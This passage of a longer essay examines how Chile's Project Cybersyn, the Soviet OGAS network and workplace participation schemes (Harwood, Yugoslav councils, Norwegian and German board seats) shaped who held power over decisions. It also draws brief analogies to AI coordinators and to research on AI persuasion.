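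Outsiders also find it hard to tell which type a system belongs to. A company could have its program ask people for answers it can work out itself, such as 1 + 1, or ask for their judgment and then ignore it. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores lenders used to decide on loans. The court found that where a lender relied heavily on the score, the decision was in effect automated, even though a person at the lender seemed to make the final decision. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that the person's role was trivial monitoring, though it looked like an endpoint action.

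Even a person with a real choice needs enough information to use it. When fire broke out under the roof of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019, the alarm system alerted the monitoring office to a fire but did not give its exact location. The employee on duty, on his third day in the job, could call the fire brigade, but he first had to send a guard to check. The guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. By the time he reached the right one and someone called the fire brigade, more than 30 minutes had passed since the first alarm.

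## Cybernetic planning in Chile and the Soviet Union

The designers of Project Cybersyn, Chile's system for coordinating nationalized factories, wanted a factory's own manager to hear of trouble first and have time to fix it before the state stepped in. They worked on the system from 1971 to 1973, and enough of their letters and memories survive to check whether the autonomy they designed lasted once people used it.

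Salvador Allende won Chile's presidency in 1970 on a promise to bring in socialism without breaking the constitution. By the end of 1971, his government had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest, but it had little experience of running them. It appointed managers, called interventors. The parties in his coalition shared these posts equally, whether or not they had enough qualified people, and some interventors were incompetent or corrupt. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at CORFO, the state development agency responsible for the nationalized firms, wrote to Stafford Beer for advice.

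The project's main historian is Eden Medina, who interviewed its participants and read their papers. Her article *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006; published in Spanish as *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, 2014) describes how the system reflected the government's politics. When Beer explained his plan to Allende in November 1971, the president insisted that the system be decentralized, antibureaucratic and open to workers' participation. Beer had reserved the top level of his model for the president but, by his account, when he reached that level in his explanation, Allende said it was the people.

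### Four parts and five levels

Chile had about fifty computers, and the project got time on only one of them. The project also had 400 telex machines, which send typed messages over a wire. An earlier government had bought them and left them in storage. Beer's team planned the project's four parts around this equipment.

| Part | Purpose | How far it got by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | A telex network between the factories and Santiago | The only part the government used regularly |
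| Cyberstride | Software that looks for trouble in the factories' daily figures | Ran, but its results came late |
| CHECO | A simulator for trying out economic policies | Never left the experimental stage |
| Operations room | A place for officials and workers to view the data and decide | A prototype, never put into operation |

Beer's viable system model divided an organization into five levels. He based it on the human nervous system and thought every stable organization had this structure. The structure repeats at different scales, so a firm with five levels is part of the lowest level of the agency above it.

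| Level | Job | Inside one firm | Inside CORFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the work | Individual plants | Committees for each industry, such as textiles |
| 2 | Pass on information and coordinate | An information unit | The telex network and data processing |
| 3 | Run daily operations | The operations director | General management |
| 4 | Plan ahead | A development manager | The planning department, with the simulator and operations room |
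| 5 | Set the overall direction | The interventor | The executive vice president |

The two upper levels would intervene in daily production only when the lower three could not solve a problem. But if one division's needs conflicted with those of the others, only the top could settle the conflict, and Beer accepted that it might have to sacrifice one division for the rest. Medina finds the same tension in Allende, who promised wider freedoms but also said he supported a centralized economy in which firms follow the government's production plans.

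One member of the team later drew the model with a worker at both the first and fifth levels, to show workers contributing with their hands and their minds. CORFO's version put its own executive vice president at the fifth level.

### How a warning was supposed to travel

Suppose that a nationalized cotton mill begins to have trouble. Under Beer's design, the warning would travel like this:

1. Engineers visit the mill beforehand, draw a flowchart of production and choose a few figures to track. They set a normal range for each figure and decide how long the mill should have to correct a problem.
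2. The mill sends its figures to Santiago by telex once a day.
3. The computer discards figures that look normal and raises an alert about any that don't.
4. The alert goes to the mill's interventor, who can deal with the problem in any way.
5. If the problem outlasts the recovery time, the textile committee at CORFO hears about it.
6. If the committee can't solve it either, the alert climbs to CORFO's general management, then to a meeting in the operations room, and finally to the executive vice president.

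The figures included raw materials and energy. One figure, which the team called "social unease", was the share of workers absent that day. A worker who stayed home in protest would change it in the same way as a worker with the flu. Workers were part of what the feedback loop measured, and nobody had to ask them what was wrong.

The software used a statistical method for telling a passing blip from a lasting change. Suppose that 5 percent of the mill's workers are normally absent, and one day 15 percent are. If blips are nine times as common as lasting changes, the chance that this is a lasting change is 10 percent. Now suppose the figure is still 15 percent the next day, which happens after 5 percent of blips but 95 percent of lasting changes. The chance of a lasting change becomes:

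(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.68

A third bad day raises it to about 98 percent. The real program also looked for steady and accelerating trends, so it could in principle predict problems before they became serious.

Beer called the choice of recovery times "designing freedom". Suppose managers fix 60 of every 100 problems within two days and 95 within ten. A two-day recovery time then sends 40 problems to the state, and a ten-day recovery time sends 5. A longer recovery time gives the factory more freedom, but it also gives problems that the manager can't solve longer to spread to other factories. Engineers from CORFO and a state technology institute set the recovery times, so even on paper, a factory's freedom depended on a number that the center chose and could change.

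### What happened in use

Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered a simpler procedure. Figures from the firms reached his office every afternoon. After the computer processed them, the staff sent the results to CORFO's control room without notifying the interventors or waiting for a recovery time to run out.

Medina's book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) differs on one point. It states that the staff alerted the factory, CORFO's telex room and the project's director "all at the same time", as quoted in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notes on the book. So managers may have received the alerts after all. But in both versions they lacked the head start that the design promised, and according to the book, someone might have removed this safeguard just by walking down the hall from the telex room.

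If managers had no head start, all 100 problems in the earlier example would reach the state at once, including the 85 that managers would have fixed within five days. The managers had lost that protection, but it is unclear whether they ever lost control of a decision as a result. Officials who hear of a problem don't have to intervene, and Medina's 2006 history describes no case in which they overruled a manager because of an alert.

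The alerts were also slow. Processing on the first computer sometimes took more than 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy machine. Raúl Espejo, who directed the project's operations, later wrote that data and reports traveled with a few days' delay, which the team called "almost real time". A manager on the factory floor would probably notice a problem before an alert that took three days to arrive. Shalizi concludes that the software failed at its main purpose of catching problems early, and that busy managers therefore had little reason to keep sending it figures.

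Many managers did not bother to send their data, so the staff had to keep reminding them and sometimes offered a free telex machine in return for cooperation. Factories therefore kept some independence by neglecting the system, a protection that Beer had not designed.

Workers were even less involved. The engineers had instructions to build each factory's model with its workers' committees, but they often condescended to the workers or ignored them and dealt with management, according to Kohn, an engineer who modeled textile factories. Some engineers played down the project's political side to avoid labor disputes. Most workers never learned that the system existed. Kohn wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not seen a single manager truly motivated by the central idea. Managers accepted the work if it made traditional management more efficient, and he feared it might end in more bureaucracy.

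Medina found an exception at Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment. Its interventor said plotting the key production figures motivated the employees, who cited them when asking for bonuses. Workers could therefore use the same figures that informed the state to argue against management. But Mademsa stopped all work on the project when that interventor left, so the workers' access to the figures had depended on one sympathetic manager.

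Allende told Congress that by May 1973 the system included 26.7 percent of the nationalized firms, and that the included firms earned half of the sector's revenue. Medina describes them as connected only "to some degree". A factory that sent a few figures by telex would count, even if its workers had never met an engineer.

The controls in the operations room also opened it to male factory workers while keeping out women and clerical staff. Jacobin's *The Cybersyn Revolution* (2015) describes seven chairs in a circle, an odd number so that votes could not tie. There was no table, because people at tables shuffle papers. The screens displayed slides that graphic designers had drawn by hand. Large buttons in the armrests replaced keyboards, partly because factory workers had no typing experience. Government officials didn't either, since their secretaries typed for them, and Beer wanted no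 "girl" between the men and the machine.

### The strike of October 1972

The telex network was most useful to the government when people outside the factories refused to cooperate. In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike, partly to stop the government from creating a state trucking company. Shopkeepers, professional associations and bank employees joined in, and the strike grew to include 40,000 truckers. Chile is more than 3,000 miles long, and without trucks its factories would soon run out of materials and its cities out of food.

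Flores set up an emergency center with about twenty telex machines running at once. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day, according to *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from Medina's book. Local offices reported which roads were open, where fuel was and which trucks were free, and the center sent the trucks where the country needed them most. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, said the network let the government direct the 200 trucks still loyal to it, which amounted to one truck for every 200 truckers on strike.

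The staff ran this operation by reading and answering messages. They don't seem to have used the statistical software, the operations room or Beer's five levels, and Shalizi thinks telegrams would have worked as well. The government survived the strike but did not defeat it. The strike ended after Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet.

The truckers fit the indispensability argument closely. They had skills and equipment the government could not quickly replace, they refused together, and they won a large concession. Better coordination made each remaining truck more useful, which weakened the strike without ending it. An AI coordinator could weaken a strike in much the same way, by making better use of the few drivers who keep working.

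But the truckers were not participants in Cybersyn, and their power came from owning trucks. They also did not speak for the factory workers, many of whom supported the government the truckers were trying to bring down. When truckers struck again in August 1973, the government again used the telex network to find open roads and trucks, but the network could not protect them from physical attack. By the middle of the month, 20 people had died. Flores, whom Allende had made economy minister after the first strike, had come to doubt that the system could do much about inflation, shortages or the threat of a coup. Beer drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to extend the system.

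### Can the design be defended?

Medina, the historian who documented these failures, also thinks the design is worth learning from. In *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (2015), she argues that Beer overstated how much freedom the system could bring but took care to prevent abuse. The government received only ten to twelve figures a day from each factory (her earlier history puts it at about five), so it could not see most of what happened there. It could intervene only after a factory had failed to solve a problem in the time allowed. Beer also wanted workers to build the models and control the system. An article in Jacobin concludes more bluntly that Cybersyn "did not function as a form of abusive centralized control".

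The small number of figures did protect the factories, because an official who knew how much cotton a mill used couldn't tell which workers took long lunches. But equipment limited the figures as much as principle did, since people had to type them in and one old computer had to process them. Medina points out that technology no longer provides this protection. In the invented delivery firm, an AI can follow every van by satellite, so management would have to choose not to look.

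The second protection is harder to accept, because the 2015 defense describes the rule as written, while Medina's own interviews and book describe staff who did not follow it. The system was a prototype, and a finished version might have restored the delay. But by then officials would have been used to seeing every alert immediately, and someone would have had to persuade them to give that up.

Beer's plan for the workers never got a proper trial. He proposed it in 1972 and pressed harder for it after the October strike. He wrote to Allende that workers should learn to build the models themselves instead of relying on experts. A colleague thought workers should learn to accept and even ask for expert advice, to avoid confusion over roles. The team prepared courses for workers, but the military coup of September 11, 1973 ended the project and Chilean democracy before anybody could see results.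 The coup explains the missing courses, but engineers had already ignored the workers they met before it happened.

Even if the project had succeeded, it might have harmed workers in a way Beer did not foresee. Medina warns that once workers had put their knowledge of a factory into the software, they might have lost power over time, especially under a different government.

In 1981 the systems theorist Werner Ulrich published an early critique of Cybersyn. As Medina summarizes it, he argued that the system was based on a narrow idea of worker participation, benefited the state more than the workers, and treated only the information that computers could identify as important. The absence figure illustrates the last point. If workers stay home because the canteen food makes them ill, the computer reports that something is wrong, but the reason reaches Santiago only if somebody asks. Ulrich's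 objection would apply even if the alerts had gone to managers first, as designed, because a manager can have plenty of autonomy while the workers have none.

Beer's idea for consulting the wider public had a similar weakness. In March 1972 he proposed giving a sample of households meters for signalling pleasure or displeasure at televised political speeches. The government could then respond to discontent instead of suppressing it. The team built only a few prototypes. A viewer could use the meter to show dislike of a speech, but not to explain why or ask for a speech about something else.

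Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, grants that the operations room had shortcomings, including few ways to communicate decisions to anyone outside. But he argues that Cybersyn's great contribution was its organizational model, which critics of the technology miss. He also recalls engineers agreeing on the indicators with managers and workers. This is hard to reconcile with Kohn's account, though practice may have varied between factories. Espejo has an interest in how the model is judged, since he spent decades developing it and founded a consulting firm that applied it.

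Engineers in Uruguay built a descendant of the Cybersyn software for the president's office without using Beer's model, which suggests that people can easily separate the tools from the model. Espejo admired their work, but he told their leader that they had made an information system, not a means of balancing power between the government and companies. In April 1973 Beer had warned that if a government adopted only some of the tools and kept its old ways, the tools could become instruments of oppression. That same year, the governments of Brazil, then a military dictatorship, and apartheid South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

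The Chilean evidence supports the model less than its defenders would like. Beer worked with CORFO, the president wanted decentralization, and the staff studied Beer's book, but CORFO still took up the tools and neglected the reorganization. No factory, union or court could force it to reorganize. A manager who learned that the state had seen an alert too early could complain only to the state.

### Factories with workers on the council

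While engineers were modeling the factories, many workers were gaining seats on the factories' governing bodies. The economist Andrew Zimbalist spent a year in Chile working with the national labor organization to survey 40 randomly selected nationalized factories. He reported the results in *Workers Control* (Zimbalist, 1973) two months after the coup.

Under the official rules, an administrative council of eleven ran each firm. Five members represented the workers (three blue-collar, one technical and one professional), five represented the state, and the eleventh was an administrator appointed by the state, which gave the state's side a majority of six to five. Only a handful of the largest firms followed these rules. In most firms, workers' representatives held more than half of the seats, and where they did not, several of the state's representatives were workers from the same factory.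 In many firms the workers chose the administrator.

Below the council, workers ran production committees on the shop floor. A coordinating committee, chaired by the president of the largest union, passed their suggestions upward. Apart from this role, union leaders could not serve as workers' representatives on the production committees or the council. One reason was that workers did not fully control the state and might need a union to defend them against it, which would be difficult if the union also helped run the factory. The other was that Chilean unions had focused on pay and tended to be bureaucratic.

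This separation gave workers the kind of independent base recommended in the third view, but some unions used it to protect themselves. Unions controlled by the Communist Party, and many controlled by the Christian Democrats, saw the new committees as rivals and opposed them. In these unions' factories, the committees never started or never worked well.

Zimbalist found that workers took up some decisions much sooner than others:

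| Decisions | Who made them |
|---|---|
| Safety, wages, work rules, hiring, firing, scheduling and training | Workers, almost from the start |
| Job rotation, maintenance, quality control, supplies, and the choice and modification of machinery | Workers, soon afterward |
| Investment, production plans, cash flow and prices | Mostly technical and professional staff; workers took an energetic part only in the most advanced factories |

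The pattern fits Hayek's point about the man on the spot. Workers and former foremen generally agreed that a machine's operator knew it better than any boss did. Under private owners, foremen had been discouraged from taking workers' suggestions. But workers could know a loom well without knowing how to finance a new one, so the people who had run a factory's finances before still made the decisions that shaped its future. In Pateman's terms, workers often reached full participation at the lower level but seldom at the higher level.

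Output per worker stayed the same or rose in 32 of the 40 factories and fell in the other eight. In 14 factories it rose by more than 6 percent a year. The highest wage in a firm had typically been 30 or 40 times the lowest, and the ratio dropped to between 5 and 11. Factories with more participation also tended to produce more, despite shortages of raw materials.

The best predictor of participation was how politically aware and active a factory's workers were. It also mattered whether they had seized the factory themselves or the government had taken it over by decree. The size of the firm, its type of technology, the complexity of its machinery and the workers' schooling predicted little. If this holds more widely, software for gathering employees' opinions is unlikely to produce much participation by itself.

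These are correlations, though, and Zimbalist openly sided with the workers' movement. Politically active workers may have joined committees and also worked harder because they wanted Allende's program to succeed, so participation itself might have added little to output. Managers who opposed the government had more production problems, which could have reduced both participation and output. Some of the early gains may have come from rising demand, because factories across Chile had idle capacity when wages went up. The article gives no comparison with private firms. Zimbalist and Juan Espinosa later published a longer analysis of the Chilean factories, *Economic Democracy* (1978).

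Workers also influenced which firms the state took over, although no council had been asked to decide this. Medina, drawing on the historian Peter Winn, reports that fewer than a quarter of the firms the government expropriated in its first year had been on its original list. Workers sometimes seized a factory against Allende's wishes, and a law from the 1930s allowed the state to take over firms where production had stopped. Not every addition to the list came about this way, but where one did, workers changed what the state owned without being asked. This was more influence than Cybersyn's designers ever offered them.

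### The Soviet network that the ministries stopped

Soviet planners were more ambitious than Chile's. In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed linking the whole economy by computer. His system, later known as OGAS, would have a main center in Moscow, up to 200 centers in large cities, and as many as 20,000 local ones at factories and offices. It would gather detailed data on production, supplies and labor, whereas Cybersyn collected a few figures from each factory. Glushkov expected OGAS to cost about 20 billion rubles over fifteen years and to earn back several times as much.

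In the existing system, a state committee drew up the national plan, ministries ran their industries, and factories reported to the ministries. Factory directors had good reason to hide how much their factories could produce, because planners tended to set next year's target a little above this year's output. A director whose plant could build 110 tractors might report that it could build 100 and keep the rest in reserve in case steel arrived late.

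OGAS threatened this arrangement because it would let anyone with the right clearance consult records anywhere in the network without asking the ministry that owned them. Moscow could then discover the missing ten tractors, and one ministry could check another's figures.

The historians Slava Gerovitch (*InterNyet*, 2008) and Benjamin Peters (*How Not to Network a Nation*, 2016) trace how the plan failed. The Central Statistical Administration, which collected the official figures, opposed the plan from the beginning, and the government then gave it the job of revising the plan. The agency also competed with the state planning committee for control of any future network. Reformist economists preferred to give factories more freedom and judge them by profit, a cheaper idea that the government tried in 1965.

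The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest body, held its decisive meeting on the network on October 1, 1970. The party's leader and the prime minister were both away. According to Peters, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the network and praised a more modest use of computers he had seen at a poultry farm, controlling lights and music to make hens lay more eggs. The Politburo approved computer centers for individual ministries and firms but postponed the network that would have connected them. Ministries then built separate systems, many of which could not exchange data.

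By Dahl's test, the ministries had considerable power over the plan, since the state would probably have built more of the network if they had supported it. Although they were formally subordinate to the leaders in Moscow, they also had a strong, independent base of power. They held the records, employed the specialists and ran the industries, and the leaders could not replace them without stopping the economy. Chile's factory managers were also formally subordinate but had much less to bargain with, although they too could fail to send their figures.

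OGAS might have failed for other reasons. It was extremely expensive, and Soviet computers were unreliable. More data might not have produced good plans if the people supplying it still gained from hiding what they had. Much of the story of obstruction also comes from Glushkov, who had cause to blame the officials who turned him down.

The ministries' resistance also did nothing to decentralize the economy. The ministries had defended their own control over information rather than anyone's right to take part in planning, and they kept giving orders to factories by the old methods. The tractor plant's director could still hold back ten tractors, but the workers who built them had no more say over the target than before.

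## Whether workers who take part in management change its decisions

The workers at the Soviet tractor plant had no formal part in management. Elsewhere, companies and governments have given workers a formal role, from discussing how to fold pajamas to holding half the seats on a company's board. By Dahl's test, these workers have power if management would have acted differently had the workers judged differently. Few studies measure this directly. Researchers usually record something close to it, such as who speaks at meetings or what happens to wages, so their results need some interpretation.

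### The pajama factory

*Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948) reports the best-known experiment on worker participation, which Lester Coch and John French ran in 1947 at the Harwood company's pajama factory in Marion, Virginia. Coch was the personnel manager, and French was a psychologist who advised the company. Whenever Harwood changed a job, output fell and workers quit. Coch and French wanted to see whether workers would resist less if they helped plan the change. The workers earned piece rates, and standard output was 60 units an hour.

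| Group | Part in the change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 pressers | Managers changed the job and the piece rate, gave their reasons and took questions | Output stayed near 50 units an hour, and three workers quit within 40 days |
| 13 folders | The group chose a few members to help work out the new job and rate | Output reached 61 units an hour within 14 days, and nobody quit |
| Two groups of 8 and 7 | Everyone helped design the new job and set the rate | Output recovered fastest and ended about 15 percent above its old level, and nobody quit |

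The two smallest groups made so many suggestions that the stenographer had trouble writing them all down, so their members probably did affect how they worked. But Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017) point out in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* that workers influenced only the methods and the piece rates, while management had decided in advance that the jobs would change and costs would fall. In *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, Desmond and Wilson (2018) find no sign that management would have accepted a lower production target if a group had wanted one.

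Management also supplied the facts. To show why costs had to fall, it held up two similar garments and told the workers that one had sold in 1946 for twice the price of the other in 1947. Desmond and Wilson point out that US consumer prices rose by 17 percent between June 1946 and March 1947. A general price index doesn't show what one pair of pajamas sold for, but someone trained to negotiate piece rates would have known to question management's comparison.

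Workers at the Harwood factory had recently joined the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union, which at the end of 1946 had won the right to negotiate their piece rates. William Gomberg, the head of the union's engineering section, later said that the union had not known about the experiment. Harwood's president, Alfred Marrow, called this improbable but agreed that the company had not announced it. The workers who took part most fully in setting their rates may therefore have done so without the one organization that could have checked management's figures.

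The experiment is also weak as a comparison. Coch and French did not assign workers to the groups at random, and the pressers already had an informal limit on output. They had picked on a member who produced too much, and she nearly doubled her output when she later worked apart from them. Coch and French partly addressed this problem by breaking up the pressers' group after 32 days, reuniting 13 of its members two and a half months later for another new job, and letting them all help plan it. This time the pressers soon reached the standard, but they had been scattered around the factory in between, which may have ended the informal limit by itself.

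A less famous episode at the same factory is better evidence that workers influenced management. During the Second World War, before the union arrived, management let employees elect representatives to a joint committee on condition that it did not discuss wages or hours. The representatives made a small request, for a minute of silent prayer each day for members of the military. Management disliked losing the working time but eventually changed its mind and agreed to five minutes once a week. The committee was later able to discuss wages, overtime and vacations.

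French repeated the experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory with Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås (*An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory*, 1960). Some groups helped plan a change of product and others did not. The groups that helped could discuss matters such as training and who would do which job, but not piece rates or how much to produce. Their output was no higher than that of the other groups.

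French and his colleagues suggested that these decisions had too little to do with output, and that workers may not have regarded this kind of participation as legitimate. *Some Personality Determinants of the Effects of Participation* (Abdel-Halim and Rowland, 1975) cites the Norwegian study for the idea that participation works to the extent that people see it as legitimate or relevant to their work. Norwegian workers were used to having a union speak for them, so an invitation from management to settle things directly could look like an attempt to bypass the union. In this case, though, the union knew about the experiment.

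### When one side knows much more

At Harwood, management knew more than the workers about costs and prices. In *Participation and Power Equalization* (1970), the Dutch psychologists Mulder and Wilke tested how participation affects power under such conditions. They expected it to make power less equal when one side is much more expert, although many people believed that it evened power out. They reasoned that joint decisions give experts opportunities to use their knowledge, so the people who know less hear more arguments they can't answer and agree more often.

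In the experiment, each participant considered a complex problem and stated a preferred solution. The participant then dealt with a partner who argued for the opposite solution. This partner was a "paper stooge", a fictional person who existed only in written material. The researchers varied two things:

- **Expertise.** The partner had either more or less of the relevant information.
- **Participation.** The participant took part in the decision with the partner to either a greater or a lesser extent.

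Afterward, the researchers asked for the participant's preference again and counted a move toward the partner's solution as influence. They predicted that a partner with more information would have more influence, and that this influence would increase the more the participant took part. The results strongly supported both predictions.

The second prediction is about a combination of conditions, which is easier to see with numbers. These are invented and give the share of participants who switch to the partner's solution:

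| | Little participation | Much participation |
|---|---|---|
| Partner knows slightly more | 20% | 25% |
| Partner knows much more | 35% | 65% |

Participation raises the partner's influence by 5 percentage points when the two sides know roughly the same amount, and by 30 points when the partner knows far more.

The main limitation is that the expert partner existed only on paper, so the experiment could show how far the expert influenced the participant but not how far the participant might have influenced a real expert. A real manager who spends an hour with the drivers may learn that a route is impossible and drop it. Mulder and Wilke also counted any change of mind as influence, whether or not it was an improvement. A participant who switched because the partner had better information may have been sensible to do so.

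In the Dutch experiment, more exchange gave the better-informed side more influence, and later work suggests that the same happens with AI. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. In one comparison, a conversation changed people's opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a short written message from the same model did. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

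But these models had instructions to persuade. An AI that coordinates deliveries could instead have instructions to present both sides, and it could change its plan when a driver objects. People can also use a different AI to check what the first one tells them. If the workers at Harwood had been able to look up clothing prices, they might have asked about the two garments. The Dutch result applies most directly to a panel that gets all its information from the coordinator and can't get the coordinator to change its plan.

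### Yugoslav workers' councils

Yugoslavia gave workers much more formal power than Harwood did. Under a 1950 law, the employees of each firm elected a workers' council, which approved the firm's plans and accounts. The councils later gained more control over investment, pay and the choice of director. No private owner could overrule them. On paper, this came close to what Pateman called full participation at the level of the whole enterprise.

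*Workers' Participation: Who Participates?* (1975), by the Yugoslav researcher Josip Obradović, draws on three years of council meetings in 20 firms. Observers recorded who spoke, for how long, and whose proposals the council accepted. Managers and specialists dominated, especially on economic questions. Members who had more education or belonged to the Communist Party were also more active. In *Workers' Councils* (1965), the sociologist Jiri Kolaja reported much the same in two Belgrade factories, though workers there had more to say on subjects close to their own lives, such as housing.

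Mulder and Wilke's hypothesis fits these meetings well. The director's staff prepared the proposals and knew the figures, while a machine operator had to judge an investment plan after a day at work. Council members also served limited terms, so many left just as they were learning to read the accounts.

Like voting records, meeting minutes are an imperfect guide to who has power, because a director may avoid proposing dismissals that the council would refuse. Asking employees who has influence partly avoids this problem. For *Hierarchy in Organizations* (1974), Arnold Tannenbaum and colleagues asked factory employees in five countries how much say each level of the organization had over what went on. Influence was more evenly spread in the Yugoslav factories than in the Italian and Austrian ones, but less evenly than in Israeli kibbutz factories. Yugoslav employees still reported that managers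 had more influence than ordinary workers. However, people in a country that officially runs on self-management may feel they ought to say that workers have some influence.

The councils' effect is easier to see in pay. After a 1961 reform gave firms more freedom to divide up their income, pay rose much faster than output per worker, and the authorities soon restored some of the controls. This suggests that employees' wishes mattered, but it doesn't show that workers prevailed over managers, because managers got raises too and both groups had an interest in paying out more and investing less.

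Workers and managers often disagreed about how to divide the money, and workers did not always rely on the council to settle the dispute. Yugoslavia had well over a thousand strikes between 1958 and 1969. Most were short, and managers often gave in quickly. Workers would have had little reason to strike if they had controlled their firms through the councils. The strikes suggest that workers could win something by refusing to work that they could not win through a majority of council seats.

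### From the boardroom to the shop floor in Norway

After the Second World War, Norway put employee representatives on the boards of five large companies that the state wholly or partly owned. By the early 1960s many people doubted that this had achieved much, and the national confederations of unions and employers jointly asked social scientists to investigate. The Australian psychologist Fred Emery and the Norwegian psychologist Einar Thorsrud reported on the five companies in *Form and Content in Industrial Democracy* (1969).

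A study of five companies found that employee representatives on their boards had little effect on how the companies ran or on how much say other employees had in their work. Board members had a duty to act in the company's interest, and unions and management settled the main conflicts between employees and the company in wage negotiations. Representatives could adopt the other directors' outlook and lose their distinct role, or oppose them and be outvoted. Five companies are too few for firm conclusions, and the study had no comparable group of companies without representatives, so its main contribution was to describe why a board seat might change so little.

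The researchers then turned to daily work. *Industrial democracy Experiments in Norway in the 1960s* (Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen, 2020) describes a project in which industrial democracy meant both seats in the boardroom and a greater say on the shop floor. The project included four field experiments. *Socio-Technical Approach to Problems of Process Control* (Engelstad, 2022) reports on the one in the chemical pulp department of the Hunsfos paper mill, where the researchers redesigned jobs between 1964 and 1967 to give groups of workers more control over the process. They aimed to reduce the alienation caused by splitting work into small, repetitive tasks.

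At this level, workers could make decisions and see the results the same day. Stephens argues that schemes have more potential to involve workers when they decide things directly than when they only elect representatives. But decisions made higher up could still undo the arrangement. In another of the four experiments, at a wire-drawing mill in Oslo, the workers shared out the machines among themselves and produced more. Under the bonus system, they then earned more than better-qualified workers elsewhere in the company. This upset the company's pay structure, over which the group had no say, and the new arrangement did not last.

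Norwegian programs of this kind continued for three decades. In *Local development and institutional change*, Ovale counts five generations of them, the last ending in 1993. Ovale assumes that organizations now need participation to develop and use people's abilities. If so, a company has reason to let workers decide something only when that improves its performance.

Norway extended board representation to private companies in 1972, when a law let employees of larger firms elect up to a third of the board. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (2020), by Christine Blandhol, Magne Mogstad and colleagues, found that workers in firms with worker representatives earned more and had more stable incomes. But these firms were also larger and more unionized, and once the researchers accounted for this, the representatives appeared to make little difference to pay.

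### A third of the seats, or half

Germany has the strongest evidence on board seats because it changed the law abruptly. German companies have an executive board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. Until 1994, the law required all but a few stock corporations to let workers elect a third of the supervisory board. A reform kept this requirement for existing corporations but ended it for those founded after August 10, 1994, if they had fewer than 500 employees.

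*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared corporations founded shortly before the date with those founded shortly after it. Older firms might pay more simply because they are older, so the paper also compared limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, founded in the same two periods. If the older firms paid 3 percent more than the newer ones in both groups, the difference would come from age, and the effect of the board seats would be zero.

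The estimated effect of workers' board seats on wages was close to zero, and the results rule out a gain of more than about 4 percent. Estimates for American union members typically show a gain of 10 to 20 percent. Board seats also had no effect on the gap between high and low wages within a firm, or on the share of revenue that went to labor. According to a summary for the Cato Institute (2021), the effect was no larger in industries where works councils were common or where firms had especially high profits to share.

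Wages may be a poor measure of workers' influence, though, because supervisory boards don't set them. The boards do make decisions about investment, and worker representatives may have affected those. According to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study by Jäger and colleagues, firms with worker representatives had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital, such as buildings and machinery. An earlier version of the study (Jäger and colleagues, 2019) also reported less outsourcing and somewhat more skilled employment. Workers who expect to stay at a firm have good reason to want new machinery there and to oppose outsourcing.

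Two of the researchers, Jäger and Schoefer, have since described the effect on capital more cautiously. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), they write that firms with worker representatives have, if anything, slightly more capital relative to their other inputs. They are more confident that these representatives did not reduce investment. That finding contradicts a well-known 1979 prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that workers with a share of control over a firm would start "eating it up" by turning its assets into benefits for themselves.

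A third of the seats on a supervisory board gives workers little power to change management's decisions. The table shows how many shareholder representatives the workers' side has to win over to get a majority.

| Rule | Workers' seats | Shareholders' seats | Extra votes workers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third, usually for 500 to 2,000 employees | 4 | 8 | 3 shareholder representatives |
| One half, for more than 2,000 employees | 6 | 6 | 1 shareholder representative |
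| Coal and steel, under a 1951 law | 5 | 5 | The one neutral member |

Workers who hold half the seats still lose if the shareholder representatives stay united, because the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, casts a second vote to break a tie. But if one shareholder representative changes sides, the workers have a majority. Workers can win without any shareholder representative's support only in coal and steel.

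Some evidence suggests that it matters whether workers hold a third or half of the board seats. *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider, 2018) examines German firms during downturns in their industries. Firms in which workers held half of the seats were more likely to keep their skilled employees, who accepted wages about 3 percent lower in return for the security. Unskilled workers got no protection. This comparison is less reliable than the one based on the 1994 reform, because only the largest firms have to give workers half the seats, and large firms may treat their staff differently for other reasons. If the result is right, the worker representatives changed an important decision, but mainly for the benefit of skilled employees.

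Jäger and Schoefer find small effects elsewhere too. Finland gave employees of firms with at least 150 workers a right to representation in 1991, and wages rose slightly while output per worker rose more. France introduced worker directors in large firms in 2015, with results similar to those in Germany and Finland, although relations between workers and managers are much worse in France. A comparison of ten major reforms in Europe between 1960 and 2019 found no clear effect on wages or economic growth, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

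Firms don't seem to stay just below the size at which they would have to admit worker representatives, so they probably don't expect the representatives to do them much harm. That may be because the representatives change little, or because they change decisions in ways that managers don't mind or even welcome.

Jäger and Schoefer give three reasons for the small effects. Workers almost always hold a minority of the seats. Many European managers already consult their staff informally, so a formal seat adds little. And unions and labor laws may already have dealt with the problems that representatives would otherwise raise. Under the last two explanations, workers could have a lot of influence by other routes even where the measured effect of a seat is small.

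### Works councils and the power to say no

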